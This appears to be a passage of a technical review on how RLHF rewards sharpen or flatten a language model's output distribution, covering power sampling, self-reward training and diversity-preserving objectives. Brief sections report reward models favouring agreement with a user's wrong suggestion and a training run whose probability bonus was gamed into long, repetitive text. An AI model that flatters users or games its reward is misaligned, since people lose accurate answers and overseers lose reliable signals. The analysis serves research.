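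*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compares groups of words more systematically. It uses 54 versions of the question and two psychological word lists, one about individual achievement ("success", "skills") and one about relationships ("love", "friends"). Reward models built on Llama ranked the achievement words higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked the relationship words lower. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing.

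The same split appeared in the log-probabilities of a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, both before and after instruction tuning. To find out whether it came from the preference data, the researchers trained reward models from these two starting points with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training and then persisted. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset mostly removed it. Another team's reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team used a method designed to preserve the base model's abilities.

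A reward model can therefore inherit a preference for some probable words from its base model, even if the raters had no such preference. The effect on the exponent depends on whether the policy comes from the same base model. If it does, the inherited preference adds to c. If it doesn't, the part specific to the reward model's base goes mostly into the residual reward.

The size of this effect is uncertain. The choice of base model alone accounts for 27% of the variation in how similarly the ten reward models ranked tokens. But when the 2025 paper adds the reward models' benchmark rankings to the regression, the coefficient for the base model is only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for the ranking. These figures describe similarity between reward models, so none of them is the R² required by the formula.

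### Answers of comparable quality

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 15 responses to each of 50 open-ended prompts, 18,750 in total. They also collected 12,500 judgments comparing pairs of responses. They compared the average ratings with perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is per token) under 56 language models, and with the scores of six reward models.

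Both kinds of score agreed less with human ratings when responses were similar in quality or when raters disagreed about them. Some of the drop for similar-quality responses is unavoidable, because removing very good and very bad responses leaves less variation to predict. Still, the reward models gave different scores to responses that people rated about the same.

Jiang and colleagues compared perplexity and reward with human ratings but not with each other, and the correlation between them can't be calculated from their correlations with the ratings. If each had a correlation of 0.4 with the ratings, for example, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.68 to 1. Among comparably good answers, reward might rise with probability, which would sharpen the distribution, or it might depend on something else.

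The "Ties" questions in Malik and colleagues' benchmark are a simpler version of this problem. Each has several correct answers, such as the colors of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The leading reward model scored 81 out of 100 on these questions, and others near the top ranged from 67 to 91. Even strong reward models can therefore score one color well above another, and the optimal policy at a small β would then rarely name some of the colors.

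### What else raises or lowers a score

Much of a reward model's score reflects whether a response is correct and does what the user asked. On Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the best reward model picked the right response out of four 85% of the time for factual accuracy, 78% for math and 98% for staying on topic. Likelihood alone would probably do much worse. Base-model likelihood matched the preference labels on 52% to 62% of pairs in the datasets described earlier, and a score that is right on 60% of pairs would pick the best of four about 35% of the time. This comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that the residual reward is large and much of it is useful.

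Other features affect scores even when correctness is fixed. Fein and colleagues measured several of them in their five reward models. The length columns in this table show the correlation between length and score within prompts, for general instructions and for grade-school math problems. The hedging column shows how many percentage points of accuracy a reward model loses when the correct answer begins with an expression of doubt. The last column shows how often a reward model favors a wrong answer that the user suggested, on questions it otherwise gets right.

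| Reward model | Length, general | Length, math | Loss from hedging | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.297 | 9.4 | 63% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | +0.030 | 22.6 | 58% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | +0.134 | +0.022 | 27.1 | 31% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.005 | 23.1 | 24% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.024 | 30.6 | 43% |

Length has the clearest link to likelihood. Longer responses are usually less probable as a whole, so rewarding length makes c more negative. If length accounted for nearly all the variation in log-probability, the figures for general instructions would imply correlations of −0.17 to +0.06 between reward and log π_ref.

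The direction of the length effect also depends on the test. Fein and colleagues had a model rewrite correct math solutions at more than twice the length. The older DeBERTa reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong one 50% of the time when the correct one was concise and 84% when it was verbose. The four newer reward models, which had training data meant to remove the length bias, overcorrected, and their accuracy fell from 75–85% with concise solutions to 56–71% with verbose ones.

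Hedging probably has the opposite effect on c. An opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds tokens and usually makes a response less probable as a whole, so penalizing it makes c more positive. The effect could reverse if probability is measured per token, because the words in a stock phrase are easy to predict.

Agreement with the user is harder to classify. Having a suggested answer in the prompt may make repeating it more probable, but Fein and colleagues didn't measure this. They found that agreement is hard to separate from useful signals. When they removed the direction that tracked agreement from one reward model's internal activity, its agreement with wrong suggestions on one set of tasks fell from 37% to 16%. But its agreement with helpful suggestions, on questions it had got wrong, also fell, from 57% to 17%.

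Formatting also affects scores. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring short sequences, and several of the results contained Markdown bold markers. The lowest-scoring single tokens for one Llama-based reward model were mostly code fragments. These fragments are also very improbable as answers, so they would add to a positive slope. But they have little effect on c, which depends on typical samples, because a reference model would almost never produce them.

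### How much of a reward acts like a temperature

These measurements suggest a range of correlations to try, although none of them gives c for whole responses sampled from a reference model. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within a prompt, log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 15 nats, and the two are jointly normal. The table uses three correlations: the most negative one implied by length alone, a typical size from Fein and colleagues' comparison with likelihood, and Tan and colleagues' pooled figure.

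| Correlation of reward with log π_ref | R² | c | T at β = 0.1 | T at β = 0.01 | Entropy lost at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 3% | −0.011 | 1.13 | none (γ is negative) | 25 nats |
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.007 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 65 nats |
| 0.38 | 14% | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 107 nats |

In all three cases, a temperature change accounts for at most 14% of the variance in the tilt. At β = 0.1, the temperature part typically changes a response's log-probability by 1 to 4 nats, and the residual part changes it by 9 to 10. For comparison, the typicality slope estimated from human ratings would correspond to a correlation of about 0.03 for 300-token responses.

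The share of variance understates the effect on diversity. Raising the correlation from −0.17 to 0.38 more than quadruples the entropy lost. Even the sign of c is uncertain, since Tan and colleagues' single responses suggest a positive slope and their temperature comparison a negative one. The evidence that most of a reward is not temperature-like is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much the rest sharpens the distribution, or whether it does so at all.

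## Training on the model's own probability compared with training on task reward

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty about the likelihood weight c by choosing the reward themselves. If they choose log π_ref, the optimum is exactly a sequence-level temperature change. They can then compare this optimum with the result of training on a task reward, which is usually an automatic check of the final answer. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics or code because such checks are reliable there.

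### Power sampling

The result that prompted the comparison involved no training on the model's own probability. Karan and Du, in *Reasoning with Sampling*, used their accept-or-reject procedure to sample from a model's power distribution, π_ref^γ, with γ = 4. They compared this with GRPO training on math problems with known answers. This table gives the percentage correct on one attempt at 500 competition math problems (MATH500), 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and 198 science questions (GPQA Diamond):

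| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Token-level T = 1/4 | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Token-level T = 1/4 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
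| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Token-level T = 1/4 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

With the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval. This suggested that reinforcement learning might mostly sharpen what a model already does. But sampling at a low temperature accounts for roughly 60% to 80% of power sampling's gain on MATH500 with a small fraction of the computation, since power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Power sampling's largest win, 73.2 against 13.4, was over a GRPO run that barely improved Phi's math and made its code worse.

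It's also doubtful that the procedure reaches the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, point out that the drafts it compares often differ by tens of nats, so at γ = 4 it almost always keeps the more probable one. They find similar failures in faster methods. Power-SMC starts with 64 parallel drafts, but within 64 tokens the weights concentrate on about eight of them. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates the value of each continuation from trial completions, and Talwar and colleagues argue that the most probable trial dominates the estimate.

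If these methods mainly select probable responses, simpler selection should work about as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 drafts at a low temperature and repeatedly kept the four most probable. Their method scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for Power-SMC. Response length suggests that Karan and Du's sampler does not match the power distribution it targets. The exact distribution would normally favor short responses, but their samples averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling.

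### Training a model to match the power distribution

Akiyoshi Tomihari and Issei Sato, in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, move the computation required for power sampling into training. When the reward is log π_ref, the objective equals −β KL(π ‖ π_γ) plus a constant, where π_γ is the power distribution with exponent γ = 1 + 1/β. For example, γ = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. Optimizing this objective directly requires new samples from the model throughout training.

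They instead minimize KL(π_γ ‖ π), which has the same optimum if the model can represent π_γ. The only part of this divergence that depends on π is the average of −log π(y | x) over responses drawn from π_γ. Minimizing it is therefore ordinary supervised fine-tuning on power samples. They used Karan and Du's sampler to answer 500 training problems, then fine-tuned the model on its own answers. These are the MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

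| Model | Ordinary sampling | Token-level T = 1/4 | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8 | 68.3 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuned on power samples | 64.3 | 72.2 | – |

With ordinary sampling, the fine-tuned model achieved about two-thirds of power sampling's gain. The 72.2% score comes from sharpening the model a second time, and it exceeds power sampling's score by about as much as results vary between random seeds. When Tomihari and Sato changed the sampler to accept only more probable drafts, which is the limit of infinite γ, it scored 72.8%. We can therefore infer little from the score about which exponent the sampler reached.

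They also tried reinforcement learning with the self-reward. GRPO at β = 0.04, 0.10 and 0.33 scored between 49.5% and 52.2% with ordinary sampling, about the same as the original model. For a reward of log π_ref, β = 0.04 should give an exponent of γ = 26, and so a far sharper distribution than the one power sampling targets. Length normalization may explain why the scores barely changed, because the paper's experiments measure self-reward as the average log-probability per token. If the GRPO reward was also an average, the exponent for a 600-token response would be only 1 + 1/(0.04 × 600), or about 1.04, and the formula would predict almost no change.

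Their theory also shows that sharpening, like any tilt, makes behaviors that correlate with its reward more common. Since the reward here is log π_ref, a little sharpening raises accuracy on a task only if correct responses tend to be more probable. Huang and colleagues found this pattern in one model's answers to math problems. Tomihari and Sato also tested a model with random weights, whose probabilities are unrelated to correctness. Power sampling raised the probability of the model's responses, but accuracy stayed at zero.

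Talwar and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on whole-response probability, using β(γ − 1) log π_ref as the reward. They started from token-level temperature 1/γ, so the model had to learn only the difference between the token-level and sequence-level distributions. Compared with low-temperature sampling alone, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with γ = 4 raised accuracy from 75.4% to 78.4% on MATH500 and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA. The gains for Phi-3.5-mini were smaller or absent. Training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B caused its responses to collapse to extremely short lengths.

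Some self-rewards do not produce a power distribution. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) analyzes a reward equal to p, the current model's total probability of all responses that reach the same final answer. An update multiplies each response's probability by exp(p/β). If two answers have totals of 60% and 40% and β = 0.1, the odds of the first over the second rise from 1.5 to about 11. This sharpens the distribution over answers, but responses that reach the same answer keep their relative probabilities.

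### Four targets with the same training method

None of these experiments compares self-reward with task reward under the same training method. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, do so with four targets, here with γ for the exponent they call α:

| Target | Reward | KL penalty | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-reward maximum | r_task | None | Only responses with the highest r_task |
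| Tilted sampling | r_task | β times divergence from π_ref^γ | Proportional to π_ref^γ exp(r_task/β) |
| Pure sharpening | log π_ref | None | The most probable response |
| Tempered sampling | None | Divergence from π_ref^γ | Proportional to π_ref^γ |

Tilted sampling has the same form as the earlier split of a reward into a temperature part and a residual part. But if the task reward is correlated with log π_ref, it would also add to the exponent.

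The reference models had already gone through instruction tuning. Mittal and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B for 500 steps on competition math, and Qwen3-4B for 1,000 steps on a harder set. They tested the smaller models on MATH500 and Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, and the larger one on three recent high-school competitions. This table gives accuracy on one attempt:

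| Model and test | Before training | Power sampling, γ = 4 | Pure sharpening, stopped early | Pure sharpening, final | Task reward, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH500 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3B, Minerva | 10.8 | 19.3 | 12.2 | 0.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, MATH500 | 58.3 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Minerva | 23.0 | 30.7 | 25.2 | 10.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
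| Qwen3 4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

Training on task reward improved every score and stayed stable to the end, while pure sharpening helped at first and then collapsed. The scores from stopping sharpening early also depend on outside information, because someone has to check answers to know when accuracy has peaked.

On the easier tests, methods that only search for probable responses could match training on task reward. Power sampling did so on Minerva. Beam search, which extends several probable partial responses in parallel, reached 69.2% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5, compared with 66.9% for training on task reward.

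Power sampling scored below ordinary sampling on the competition problems, but this is weak evidence against the power distribution. At γ = 1 the power distribution is the model's own distribution, so a correct sampler should score the same as ordinary sampling. At that setting, the sampler in these experiments scored 22.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 29.5% for ordinary sampling, and 47.7% compared with 58.3% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5. It was evidently losing accuracy for some reason unrelated to sharpening.

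### Why sharpening collapses and task reward does not

Training reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so Mittal and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective rather than the optimizer. Longer responses tend to be less probable, so the most probable response may stop almost immediately, without solving the problem.

To test this, they trained models on responses of a fixed length, ignoring the end-of-response token when computing probability. With pure sharpening, this raised the final MATH500 score from 1.9% to 44.5% for Llama and from 19.6% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5. Fixing the length hardly affected training on task reward.

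The tilted-sampling runs show how much task reward is needed to prevent the collapse. These are final MATH500 scores for Qwen2.5-3B, with responses of variable length:

| γ | No task reward | β = 0.01 | β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
| 1.25 | 61.7 | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 66.4 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 65.6 |

The formula may explain why the bottom row changes so abruptly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the wrong answer is d nats more probable under the reference model, the correct one becomes the more probable of the two only if 1/β is greater than γd. At γ = 4 and β = 0.01, d must be below 25 nats, but a full solution can easily be more than 25 nats less probable than a very short wrong reply. Lowering β to 0.0001 raises the limit to 2,500 nats.

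Without task reward, mild sharpening was stable for the Qwen models but not for Llama, whose MATH500 score at γ = 1.25 reached 43.3% and then fell to 38.5%. With Qwen3-4B, tempered sampling at γ = 1.25 ended at 35.2% on AIME 2024, 28.3% on AIME 2025 and 15.3% on HMMT. Its gains were half as large as those from task reward on AIME 2024, about 15% as large on AIME 2025 and about 80% as large on HMMT. Part of the gain may come from shorter responses, since training capped them at 4,096 tokens. If the tests had a similar cap, a model that writes shorter solutions would finish more of them.

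Adding the same mild sharpening to a strong task reward (β = 0.0001) made no consistent difference. When γ rose from 1 to 1.25, the scores went from 45.3% to 44.2%, from 35.8% to 32.2%, and from 16.0% to 18.1%. Each competition has only 30 problems, so each of these differences is about one problem or less.

### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. According to *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026), they usually take a gain that shrinks as k grows as a sign of sharpening, and one that lasts as a sign that the model can solve more problems. The paper adds that pass@k can't prove that a model has found strategies outside its original distribution.

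The exact optima differ clearly on this measure. Suppose a reference model answers two problems correctly 80% of the time and a third 20% of the time, and always gives the same wrong answer when it fails. It scores 60% on average with one attempt and 99% with 16.

- Sharpening with γ = 4 makes the model nearly always right on the first two problems, but right only 0.4% of the time on the third. The average rises to 67% on one attempt and falls to 69% on 16.
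- A task reward of 1 for correct answers, with β = 0.1, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 22,000 on every problem. Both averages rise above 99.9%.

At its exact optimum, a task reward with a reliable checker therefore can't lower pass@k on any problem, whatever k is. Yet trained models do sometimes get worse at large k. In Karan and Du's MATH500 experiment, GRPO's advantage faded as k grew, while power sampling stayed ahead of GRPO at every k above 1 and ended level with the original model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a run in which training on task reward raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8, but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. (Those last two figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so with a test set that small the drop would be one problem.)

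The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Matrenok and colleagues point out that under the one-attempt reward, raising the success rate on an easy problem from 90% to 100% counts as much as raising it on a hard one from near zero to 10%. The first is often much easier, so training can concentrate on problems the model already solves and may make rare solutions to hard ones even rarer.

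Mittal and colleagues' fixed-length runs match the pattern in the three-problem example. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH500, pure sharpening raised pass@1 from 58.3% to 60.0% but lowered pass@16 from 87.5% to 79.6%. Task reward raised both metrics, to 65.8% and 89.4%. The Llama results were similar.

On the competition problems, sharpening did better over many attempts than this would suggest. These are pass@16 scores for Qwen3-4B:

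| Test | Before training | Tempered, γ = 1.25, final | Pure sharpening, stopped early | Task reward, stopped early | Task reward, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.6 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 48.9 | 52.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | 21.1 | 28.9 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 32.2 |

Among early-stopped models, sharpening beat task reward on two of the three tests, though by only about one problem each time. Talwar and colleagues also found that training toward γ = 1.5 improved pass@k at large k, while larger exponents reduced it. They suggest that mild sharpening brings out correct reasoning that the model rarely samples. Pass@k at moderate k is therefore a poor test for distinguishing the two kinds of training, since a temperature change can also raise it.

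### What equal scores show

Accuracy on one attempt depends only on the total probability of correct responses, averaged over problems. One model might solve 75% of problems every time and never solve the rest, while another solves every problem 75% of the time. Both score 75% on one attempt, but if a problem counts as solved when at least one of 16 attempts is correct, the first still scores 75% and the second scores nearly 100%. Even two models with equal scores for every number of attempts could divide their probability differently among correct solutions.

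In Karan and Du's experiments, power sampling scored 74.8% on MATH500 and GRPO scored 78.5%, but GRPO's responses clustered tightly at the highest average log-probabilities under the original model, while power sampling's were more spread out. The similar scores show that the original model could already produce many correct solutions and that its own probabilities help to find them, but not that GRPO raised π_ref to a power. Testing that would require comparing the original and GRPO-trained models' log-probabilities for the same responses and checking whether the relationship is linear.

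Unequal scores don't settle whether task reward does more than change the temperature either. None of Mittal and colleagues' tempered models scored as high on AIME 2024 as the models trained on task reward, which suggests that it does. But some of the tempered models may not have fully reached the distributions they were trained to match.

### From math and code to human preferences

None of these experiments compares self-reward with a reward learned from preferences, so they don't directly test RLHF. The closest is Karan and Du's test on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model judges answers to 805 general requests. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.1% to 8.6%, while a low token-level temperature reduced it to 5.3%. With Phi-3.5-mini, the low temperature did slightly better than power sampling (18.2% against 17.7%). The GRPO models in this comparison were trained only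 on math, so their scores don't show what preference training would do.

Sharpening helps in math because correct solutions tend to be more probable. For preferences, the likelihood weight is small and may be negative for whole responses. A preference-trained model may also have less to gain from sharpening. In Tomihari and Sato's tests, power sampling raised the MATH500 score of a DPO-trained Tulu 3 model by only four points, compared with about 20 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, though the difference could have other causes.

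Adding a probability bonus can greatly reduce response quality outside math. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reward combined an automatic check of instructions with a bonus for high average probability per token. The responses became more probable, but their quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and much of the text was repetitive. A bonus for average probability favors continuing with text that is easy to predict, unlike a bonus for whole-response probability, which favors stopping early.

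The benefits of a very small β are also unlikely to carry over to open-ended writing, because a small β magnifies mistakes in the reward, and a reward model makes more mistakes than a reliable math checker. Losing alternatives also does more harm in open-ended writing. Someone who asks for ten story ideas needs ten different ones, whereas a model can get full marks on a math test by always giving the same correct solution to a problem.

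## Training objectives changed to keep diversity

Several research groups have changed the training objective so that a model keeps more of its alternatives. Their results are also evidence about how the alternatives disappear, because each change acts on a particular term of the formula. To see which term, split the KL penalty as before, but give its two parts separate weights, β for the average of log π_ref and η for the entropy:

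E_π[r(x, y)] + β E_π[log π_ref(y | x)] + η H(π)

With η = β this is the ordinary RLHF objective. For other values, the same derivation gives the optimum

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/η) exp(r(x, y)/η)

Raising η therefore shrinks the influence of reward differences and, by lowering the power on π_ref, evens out the reference model's probabilities.

### Separate weights for entropy and likelihood

Slocum and colleagues train with this objective, which they call Soft Preference Learning (SPL). (They write α for η.) Taking the power β/η outside the whole expression gives

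π(y | x) ∝ [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)]^(β/η)

The part in brackets is the ordinary optimum before normalization, so SPL's optimum is the ordinary one at a sequence-level temperature of T = η/β. Sampling at such a temperature is hard, but training toward it is no harder than DPO. The loss for a preference pair is the DPO loss with a separate weight for each model:

−log σ(η log[π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)] − β log[π_ref(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)])

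If the reward has likelihood weight c, the ordinary optimum raises π_ref to the power (β + c)/β, and SPL changes the power to (β + c)/η. Setting η = β + c makes the power 1, which would exactly undo the reward's temperature-like effect. But any η above β also weakens the residual reward, so if SPL makes a model more varied, we can't tell from that alone whether the likelihood weight or the residual reward had narrowed it.

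Slocum and colleagues also wanted models to represent minority opinions, which a small β nearly eliminates. With η = 1 and a neutral reference model, the output matches the proportions among raters. SPL also reduces the harm from a lopsided reference model. In the earlier example, the reference model favored response A by 99 to 1, while 80% of raters preferred B. The ordinary optimum at β = 1 produces B 4% of the time, but SPL with η = 1 and β = 0.1 produces it 72% of the time. Those settings correspond to a temperature of 10, though, and Slocum and colleagues got their best results at lower temperatures.

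For their chat experiments, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on preference pairs with β = 0.1 and eight values of T from 1 to 11. They compared SPL with a DPO model sampled at token-level temperatures up to 1.5, and at higher temperatures with three methods that cut off unlikely tokens. Each model wrote 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Pairing three measures of diversity with three of quality gave nine trade-off curves. SPL beat DPO with plain token-level temperature on all nine, and beat every alternative on six. The quality of SPL's responses fell at high temperatures, but they were never mostly nonsense, even at T = 11.

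This coherence is surprising, because an exact temperature change of that size should produce nonsense. Suppose that at every step ten sensible tokens share 99% of the reference model's probability, and 32,000 senseless ones share the other 1%. (Every step then has the same normalizing sum, so token-level and sequence-level temperature coincide.) Senseless tokens would make up 85% of the text at T = 2 and 99.9% at T = 11. The reward couldn't prevent this. At T = 2, 300-token responses made only of sensible tokens would have a combined log-probability of −570 nats, and a reward advantage of a few units adds only tens of nats at η = 0.2.

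So the SPL models probably never reached their optimum. The preference pairs contain mostly fluent text, so training on them does little to raise the probability of gibberish. This may explain SPL's advantage over token-level temperature as much as the difference between the two kinds of temperature does.

Slocum and colleagues also did not compare SPL at T = 2 with ordinary DPO at β = 0.2, since they kept β at 0.1 in all these runs. The two methods have the same target except that DPO leaves the power on π_ref at 1. Comparing them would show whether the extra variety comes from weakening the reward or from flattening the reference model.

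### More attempts and better-calibrated answers

For problem-solving, Slocum and colleagues trained a supervised fine-tuned Mistral-7B on a broader preference dataset, again with β = 0.1. They tested it on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH), which they grouped by difficulty. This table gives the percentage of hard problems solved in at least one attempt:

| Hard problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, token-level T = 1.1 | SPL, T = 1.1 | SPL, T = 1.2 |
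|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| MATH | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

The best SPL setting beat DPO by about 10 points on GSM8K and 4 on MATH. But the best setting differed between the two benchmarks, and on GSM8K a temperature of 1.2 was worse than no change. A token-level temperature of 1.1 gave 55% of SPL's best gain on GSM8K and 67% on MATH. With min-p sampling, which cuts off unlikely tokens, DPO did best on GSM8K and SPL did best on MATH.

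SPL did worse than DPO on easier problems. On medium GSM8K problems at T = 1.1, it solved 5.8% in one attempt, compared with 9.0% for DPO, and it was still 4 points behind after 128 attempts. Variety improves results over many attempts mainly when success is rare. Raising a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.5% to 1% raises its chance in 128 attempts from 47% to 72%, but lowering the one-attempt chance from 20% to 10% still leaves success in 128 attempts nearly certain.

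*Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for models that fix software over many steps. Adding an entropy term to preference training made repeated attempts at the same problem more varied, and it improved performance more than raising the sampling temperature of an ordinarily trained model did.

Slocum and colleagues also used two multiple-choice tests to measure calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The DPO model was less well calibrated than the SFT model it started from. Training at higher values of T soon made calibration better than the SFT model's, with similar accuracy.

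These answers are single letters, so the two kinds of temperature are equivalent, and sampling the DPO model at a higher temperature should help in much the same way. An exact temperature change would leave the top-ranked answer the same, but models trained slightly above T = 1 were more accurate than the DPO model. If accuracy here means the share of questions with the right answer ranked first, SPL must have changed some rankings. This is further evidence that these models are not exactly the DPO model at a higher temperature.

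### Equal probability for every good response

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead of the penalty. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), counts a response as good if its reward reaches a threshold τ. From the good responses in a batch it picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. Responses below the threshold keep their rewards, and each good response y gets a new one:

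r̄(x, y) = r(x, z) + β[log π_ref(z | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Among good responses only the last term varies, so the new reward is a straight line in log π_ref with slope −β. In other words c = −β, the residual reward is zero, and the exponent γ = 1 + c/β is zero too. Putting the new reward into the exponential tilt confirms this:

π_ref(y | x) exp(r̄(x, y)/β) = π_ref(z | x) exp(r(x, z)/β)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so the target gives every good response the same probability. The threshold keeps gibberish out of this flat part of the target, as long as the reward model scores gibberish below it.

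MARA removes two sources of imbalance among good responses, their different rewards and their different reference probabilities. When every correct answer earns the same reward, as in the task of generating 1 or 2 at random, only the reference probabilities cause imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that MARA produces the same training updates as giving every good response the anchor's reward and computing its KL penalty with the anchor's reference probability in place of its own. So one can equally describe MARA as relaxing the KL penalty for good responses.

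MARA changes the rewards more when β is larger. If a good response is 30 nats less probable than the anchor, its reward rises by 0.03 at β = 0.001 but by 3 at β = 0.1, which is as large as many reward differences due to quality. Longer responses tend to be less probable, so the bonus also favors longer responses among the good ones.

By contrast, *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) flattens the reference model when the reward is low, to encourage exploration where the model is failing. The exponent on π_ref approaches 0 at low reward and 1 at high reward. The method rescales next-token probabilities, so it works like a token-level temperature.

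GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on creative requests. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts with one reward model, then scored ten responses to each test prompt with a second. In this test, MARA used RLOO, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with the new rewards and either the usual or the forward KL penalty.

| Model | Training reward | Test reward | Variety of n-grams | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of response |
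|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest test rewards and the most varied wording, but it did not restore semantic diversity. Every trained model had a semantic diversity score between 0.186 and 0.193, below the original model's 0.220. This is possibly because a flat target spreads probability over strings rather than meanings, so it gives the most weight to ideas that can be worded in the most ways. Ordinary training also increased n-gram variety, so MARA did not need to restore it.

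The number of distinct kinds of response has a standard error of about 0.25 for each model, so only the forward-KL version differs clearly from RLOO. GX-Chen and colleagues' proof that the target is flat covers only the usual KL penalty, so it doesn't explain the best result in the table. They claim "no loss in quality" on their project page, which is consistent with the test rewards, but the training rewards were slightly lower than RLOO's.

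A second experiment used a model that writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, general suitability as a drug, and whether a program could find a way to make the molecule. In the harder "amide" task, every step of the synthesis had to use one common type of reaction. The yield is the number of different molecules above a reward threshold after 10,000 reward evaluations. The other columns measure structural variety, first by average dissimilarity and then by the number of well-separated molecules (circles). REINVENT is the standard algorithm that MARA modifies.

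| Task and threshold | Yield, REINVENT | Yield, MARA | Dissimilarity, REINVENT | Dissimilarity, MARA | Circles, REINVENT | Circles, MARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 0.766 | 0.761 | 67 | 59 |
| General, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 0.701 | 0.716 | 7 | 6 |
| Amide, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 0.768 | 0.766 | 35 | 36 |
| Amide, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 0.721 | 0.733 | 8 | 8 |

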